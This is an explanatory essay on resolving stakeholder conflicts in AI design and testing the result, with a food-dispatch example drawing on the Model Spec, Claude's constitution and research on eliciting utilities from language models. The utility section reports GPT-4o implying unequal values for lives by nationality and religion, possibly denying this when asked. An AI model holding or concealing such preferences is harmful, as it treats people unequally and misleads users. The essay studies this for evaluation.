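A business can restrict what a user may do with its product, but neither the business nor the user can override the root rules, which are mostly prohibitions. In examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should refuse to help make a bomb, but if a user asks for comic insults about himself, his request should generally override the default against abuse. Third parties can't give the model instructions, so they depend on the root rules, which are meant to prevent harms such as violence and mass surveillance.

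OpenAI gives its models a strict priority order, like one that puts equity before efficiency, but it ranks sources of instructions instead of values. The order makes the models more predictable, though OpenAI leaves room for judgement at the lowest level, where context can override a default. OpenAI also asks the models to follow both the spirit and the wording of an instruction.

The order helps much less when people at the same level disagree. Suppose the food dispatcher followed the Model Spec, with the food bank as the business and the charities as users. The food bank could overrule any charity. But if two charities gave conflicting instructions in the same conversation, the dispatcher would follow the later one, because under the Model Spec a newer instruction can replace an older one at the same level. That makes sense when one person changes her mind, but it is a poor way to divide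 food. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default, which is often the safest choice for a chatbot but would let the dispatcher's food spoil.

Anthropic relies more on weighing considerations. Its constitution for Claude, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, replaced a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic says it wants Claude to apply broad principles with judgement because specific rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour, such as a ban on giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

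The constitution recognises three kinds of principal that Claude acts for: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. It offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness to them against other values. Anthropic may issue narrower guidelines, for example on medical advice, and Claude should put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. The guidelines must never conflict with the constitution. Third parties aren't principals, so their protection depends on the hard constraints and on how much weight Claude gives to avoiding harm to them.

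In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar praises the constitution for including definitions, examples and a ranking of priorities. He also notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and businesses. The contrast with OpenAI is one of degree, because both companies combine fixed limits with judgement and put themselves above their customers.

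Such documents can settle many everyday conflicts between a business and its users publicly and with little effort. The harder conflicts then have to be settled when the principles are written, and the companies hold nearly all the power at that stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made this point about an earlier version of the Model Spec, in which whoever controlled the top level could change the other rules. OpenAI used public input when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025, but it still decided what to change.

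Anthropic expects to keep revising its constitution too. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that the company promise to always consult Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. That would be a useful check, but it would give no say to users, businesses or third parties, all of whom would need one in the standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

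### Deliberation and referral to a person

Stakeholders can also meet, hear evidence and try to agree on standards themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is much easier than agreeing on a scale for every possible consequence. Deliberation works best when the conflict comes from a mistake about the facts or about what other people want. It can also reveal new options. The charities and drivers might find that a small depot near the remote charities would suit everyone better than any of the three policies.

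Some people will understand each other and still disagree. A council with a deadline then has to vote, which brings back the problem of choosing an aggregation rule. Power also shifts to those who set the agenda and those who have time to attend.

An agreement may be unfair even if everyone signs it. Remote charities that would otherwise close might accept almost any offer. The Nash product has the same weakness when zero means no agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a stricter test, which requires justifying the standards to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This protects the remote charities better, but stakeholders may disagree about what is reasonable.

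If stakeholders do not reach an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that the stakeholders would hypothetically accept. This saves time but gives a great deal of power to whoever predicts what the stakeholders would accept.

*Position* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a fair procedure can endorse bad values if the participants hold them. The charities might all agree, for example, to turn away foreigners. The paper therefore requires any agreement to meet non-negotiable minimum standards. These seem necessary to protect people who don't take part, but somebody has to write them, and the people they overrule will want to know why they should accept that person's authority.

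A system can also refer hard cases to a person. With efficiency weights from 0.3 to 0.6, the dispatcher could reject Shortest route by itself and ask a supervisor to choose between Need first and Rotation. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of an assistant that explains a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer. But if the stakeholders widened the range to 0.7, each policy would rank first at some weight, so the dispatcher couldn't reject any of them and the supervisor would have to choose among them all.

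Referral moves a conflict of values, still unresolved, to someone who can give reasons and whom the stakeholders can hold responsible. This suits rare decisions that can wait, such as where to build a depot. It is less suitable for dozens of deliveries a day, because a tired supervisor may approve whatever appears first on the screen.

The designer also keeps some power by deciding which cases reach the supervisor and what happens if nobody answers. If the vans follow Shortest route whenever the supervisor is busy, the remote charities will lose on every busy day. The stakeholders should therefore agree on the default in advance, and Rotation is an obvious candidate because every group ranks it second.

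## Testing whether the finished system treats stakeholders as intended

After the food dispatcher's stakeholders agree on a rule, a floor and a default for busy days, the builder still has to check that the finished system does what they agreed to. The data, the fitted utilities or the training can introduce faults, and a single overall score will miss many of them.

### Results for each group

A test report should give each group's result beside the total. Shortest route beats Rotation by 18 to 17 on total utility, but it gives the remote charities 1 instead of 3. The hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs also did well on an overall measure, and researchers found the fault only by comparing groups.

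Where possible, these figures should be measured outside the system, for example by counting the weeks each charity went without a delivery. A test that uses the dispatcher's own estimates of utility will repeat any error in them.

Averages can hide differences within a group too. Three remote charities with utilities of 7, 1 and 1 have the same average as three with 3 each. A tester should therefore look at individual charities, though a figure based on a few deliveries varies a lot by chance.

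### Where the decision changes

Next, the tester varies the weights, scales and aggregation rule and records where the chosen policy changes. For the dispatcher, one such point is a weight of 1.5 on the remote charities. The utilities themselves need the same treatment. The remote charities' score of 3 for Rotation, for example, matters a great deal:

| Remote charities' score for Rotation | Utilitarian sum | Nash product | Maximin |
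|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.29 | Shortest route | Need first | Need first |
| Between 2.29 and 4 | Shortest route | Rotation | Need first |
| Above 4 | Rotation | Rotation | Rotation |

If the true score is 4.5, all three rules give the same result, so the stakeholders don't need to choose between them. It would make sense to measure the score more accurately before they discuss fairness further.

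Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that change which policy wins. When the scores are summed, Shortest route still wins if only the remote charities' score for Rotation rises to 3.6, or if only the drivers' score for it rises to 7.6. If both rise, Rotation wins by 18.2 to 18. A tester can find such combinations by drawing all the uncertain numbers at random many times and counting how often each policy wins.

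### Cases with an agreed answer

A correct decision is hard to define when stakeholders disagree. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting stakeholders' values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct, and that designers should also specify the properties it must have.

The easiest property to test is unanimity. A policy with utilities of 3, 2 and 3 is worse than Rotation for all three groups, so a dispatcher that picks it while Rotation is available is faulty, whichever aggregation rule it uses. Reward models sometimes fail this test, as the votes on AI-written statements showed. The tester can also swap the names of two charities with identical needs and check that their deliveries swap as well. Failing either test is strong evidence of a fault, but passing both proves little about how the system handles contested cases.

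Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, propose 15 formal properties for systems that choose between plans. They illustrate the underlying principles with a robot in a burning building full of employees. It can evacuate people, put out the fire or call the fire department. People get hurt unless it evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows until it puts out the fire. The plans open to a utilitarian robot depend on its designer's priorities:

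| What the designer scores | Plans the robot may follow |
|---|---|
| Employees' safety only | Any plan that starts with evacuation |
| Safety and the building, in one combined score | Evacuate and then put out the fire, or the reverse |
| Safety first, then the building | Evacuate and then put out the fire |

With the combined score, the robot may fight the fire while people get hurt.

Limarga and colleagues also formalise principles based on harm. "No New Harm" forbids a plan from adding harms, "Remove Harm" requires it to end existing ones, and "Harm Avoidance" requires both. All three allow a harm that would remain under every available plan. If injuries and fire damage count equally, the robot must evacuate first under No New Harm and fight the fire first under Remove Harm, and no plan satisfies Harm Avoidance.

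Eight of the 15 properties come from ethics. Consequential equivalence, for instance, requires the system to permit both or neither of two plans that end in the same state. The other seven come from social choice theory. Consistency preservation requires the system to always permit at least one plan, and of the five principles that Limarga and colleagues examine, only utilitarianism guarantees this. The Aizerman property requires that removing forbidden plans never makes another forbidden plan acceptable. All three harm principles lack this property, which leads to an odd result in the fire example. Under Harm Avoidance, the robot would stand still if its extinguisher worked but could evacuate people if it were broken, because the fire damage would then be unavoidable and the principle doesn't count unavoidable harm.

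A tester can check the dispatcher for similar behaviour by deleting options. The Chernoff property requires a permitted option to stay permitted when other options are removed. The normalised sum violates this property because it picked Need first only when the list included sending every van to the remote charities.

These properties help show whether a system follows its principle, but not whether the principle is good. Limarga and colleagues treat harm as either present or absent and leave uncertainty for later work. They also give each outcome a single goodness score, so a planner could have all the properties of utilitarianism even if one group bears every loss.

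### Single runs as well as averages

Suppose two dispatchers each run for 100 weeks and miss 50 deliveries to the same remote charity:

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deliveries | One in each of 50 weeks | Ten in each of 5 weeks |
| Average per week | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weeks with more than one missed | 0% | 5% |
| Average in the worst tenth of weeks | 1 | 5 |

The averages are the same, but the charity can probably manage a week with one fewer delivery, while a week with ten fewer may leave its clients with nothing.

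Training can also fail to account for the difference. A designer can score the average week, u(E[G]), or average the scores of all the weeks, E[u(G)], where G is one week's results and u is the utility function. These are equal when u is a weighted sum, so no fixed penalty per missed delivery can separate A from B. They can differ if u instead gives a week 18 points when the dispatcher misses at most one delivery and 0 otherwise. Both dispatchers average half a missed delivery per week, so scoring the average week gives each of them 18. Averaging the weekly scores gives A 18 and B 17.1.

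Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared the two approaches in Craftax, a survival game. They set three ethical rules: don't kill harmless creatures, don't cut more than 8 units of wood per game, and don't kill hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. They trained agents in four ways:

- Subtract a fixed penalty for each violation, in some versions also ending the game.
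- Use a weighted sum of game score and violations, trying several weights.
- Keep adjusting the penalty to hold the average number of violations within a budget.
- Judge each game separately, giving credit for the game score only if that game stays within a budget.

They then counted every violation in about 2,400 further games per setting, with no penalties or early endings. On averages they couldn't tell the methods apart, because each gave up about as much game score for the same reduction in violations. The individual games looked different. These are the results for the rule against killing, where the last method had a budget of one kill per game:

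| Training method | Average game score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each game judged separately | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average held within a budget | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 and killed harmless creatures in 95% of games.

The weighted-sum agent also killed nearly twice as often on average as the other two, which accounts for part of its bad result. The two agents with budgets are easier to compare, and the gap between them is small. The gap was much larger for the wood rule, which the agent judged game by game broke more than once in 10% of games, against 55% for the agent with an averaged budget. However, one of the training runs for that rule collapsed. The test of the rule about distant attacks was not very informative, since even the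 untrained agent almost never broke it. Because the study used one game and three training runs per setting, it is better evidence that averages can mislead than of how much they mislead elsewhere.

Even the best agent killed one creature in roughly half its games, because its budget allowed it. A designer who tolerates one missed delivery a week should expect the dispatcher to miss one often. Since deliveries don't come in separate games, the designer also has to choose the period the limit covers, which should be no longer than a charity can manage without food.

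### Reading a language model's utilities from its choices

If the dispatcher relies on a language model, nobody has written down the model's utilities, but a tester can estimate them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and made them choose. The list ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model with no preference may always answer "A". They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

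P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The larger models' choices fitted this formula well, and their preferences were cyclic (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

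To compare groups, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two amounts are equally good where their utility curves reach the same height. By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. The model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

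The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to the slope of the utility curves. If two curves have the same slope a and are separated by a gap g, the rate is e^(g/a). A gap of 0.7 gives a rate of about 2 when a is 1, but about 10 when a is 0.3. A modest preference can therefore produce an extreme rate when a model's utilities change little with quantity.

#### Do the answers depend on the question?

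The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured stayed highly correlated across translations, typing errors, rephrased questions and different option labels, which counters the common objection that models' answers shift with wording. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six models 36 variants of a question about patience, changing only people's names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rates, and the names had no significant effect.

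Changing the task has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. When that model was writing a school essay, its choices ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

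Some of this spread is probably noise, since five estimates would differ even if the task had no effect. But in a separate test of how one model ranked countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rephrasing did so in only 10%. The correlations can be high even when exchange rates are unstable because they mostly reflect easy comparisons, such as between nuclear war and a gift of money. A tester who wants to know how a model trades off one charity's needs against another's should ask it while it is doing the dispatcher's job.

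Asking for numbers instead of choices doesn't avoid the problem. If a model prices two offers, the difference should match the payment it gives as compensation for swapping one for the other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function can reproduce such answers and finds that the answers are not self-consistent. Human judges aren't a safe alternative either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 16.7% of annotators changed their harmfulness ratings by more than 30 points when the same requests were reworded.

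Another method infers how a model weighs different mistakes from the practical decisions it makes. Suppose a model throws out a crate once the chance that it has spoiled exceeds 20%. At 20%, delivering the crate and throwing it out have the same expected loss, so the model must be treating delivery of a bad crate as four times (0.8/0.2) as bad as wasting a good one. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates such ratios, which changed little when the researchers added errors averaging about 10% to the models' stated probabilities.

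#### Do the utilities affect behaviour?

A model's choices between imagined outcomes may not predict what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven recent models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so they had room to improve.

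This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't work like a person's motives, at least in the models tested, which didn't include the latest frontier models. It is less reassuring about a dispatcher, which has to choose between groups rather than write well. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations. The safest test is to give the dispatcher realistic deliveries to allocate and record who gets the food.

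### What tests of ethical competence leave out

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test language models' ethical competence. Most papers check whether a model gives the expected verdict on a prepared case:

| What the papers tested | Papers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Agreement with reference answers | 52 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
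| Whether people can steer the model towards different ethical views | 13 |
| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model can tell when it needs more information | 3 |

By one count, only a single paper required models to find the morally relevant facts in unfiltered information. The other papers state those facts in the question. A typical test might tell the dispatcher that a charity has had no food for three weeks and ask what to do. In actual use, the dispatcher would have to notice that gap in a long delivery log.

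When reasonable people disagree, a reference answer depends on how someone combined their judgements. A majority vote of the dispatcher's three groups would make Shortest route the correct answer and count Rotation as a mistake. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. This seems a better standard for contested cases, though someone must decide what range is acceptable.

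None of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdicts. A tester could begin to check this with the dispatcher. If the dispatcher's stated reason for choosing a charity is a three-week gap, the tester can remove the gap from the log and see whether the choice changes.

### The record a reviewer should see

An outside reviewer can't repeat these tests without knowing what the stakeholders agreed to. For the dispatcher, a useful record might look like this, with the council being the one proposed earlier for setting the floor:

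| Decision | What the record contains | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | The groups included, their weights, and any groups left out, with reasons | The council |
| Data | The exact questions, the dates, the number of answers from each group and the factors nobody asked about | The operator, after each group checked its own answers |
| Scale | The unit and zero point, and the evidence for comparing one group's gains with another's losses | The council, with expert advice |
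| Rule | The aggregation rule, and what the other rules would have chosen | The council |
| Floors | The minimum for each group, the period it covers and what happens if no policy meets it | The council, with the remote charities' agreement recorded separately |
| Tests | Results for each group, the worst weeks, the points where the decision changes and the contexts used to question any language model | An auditor the operator doesn't employ |

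A charity that loses its deliveries needs the names to know whom to ask. A complaint about the zero point should go to the council, and one about missing answers to the operator. The record also needs dates and version numbers. If the operator replaces the language model or adds a fourth policy, the old test results no longer apply to the system in use, and the auditor must rerun the tests.
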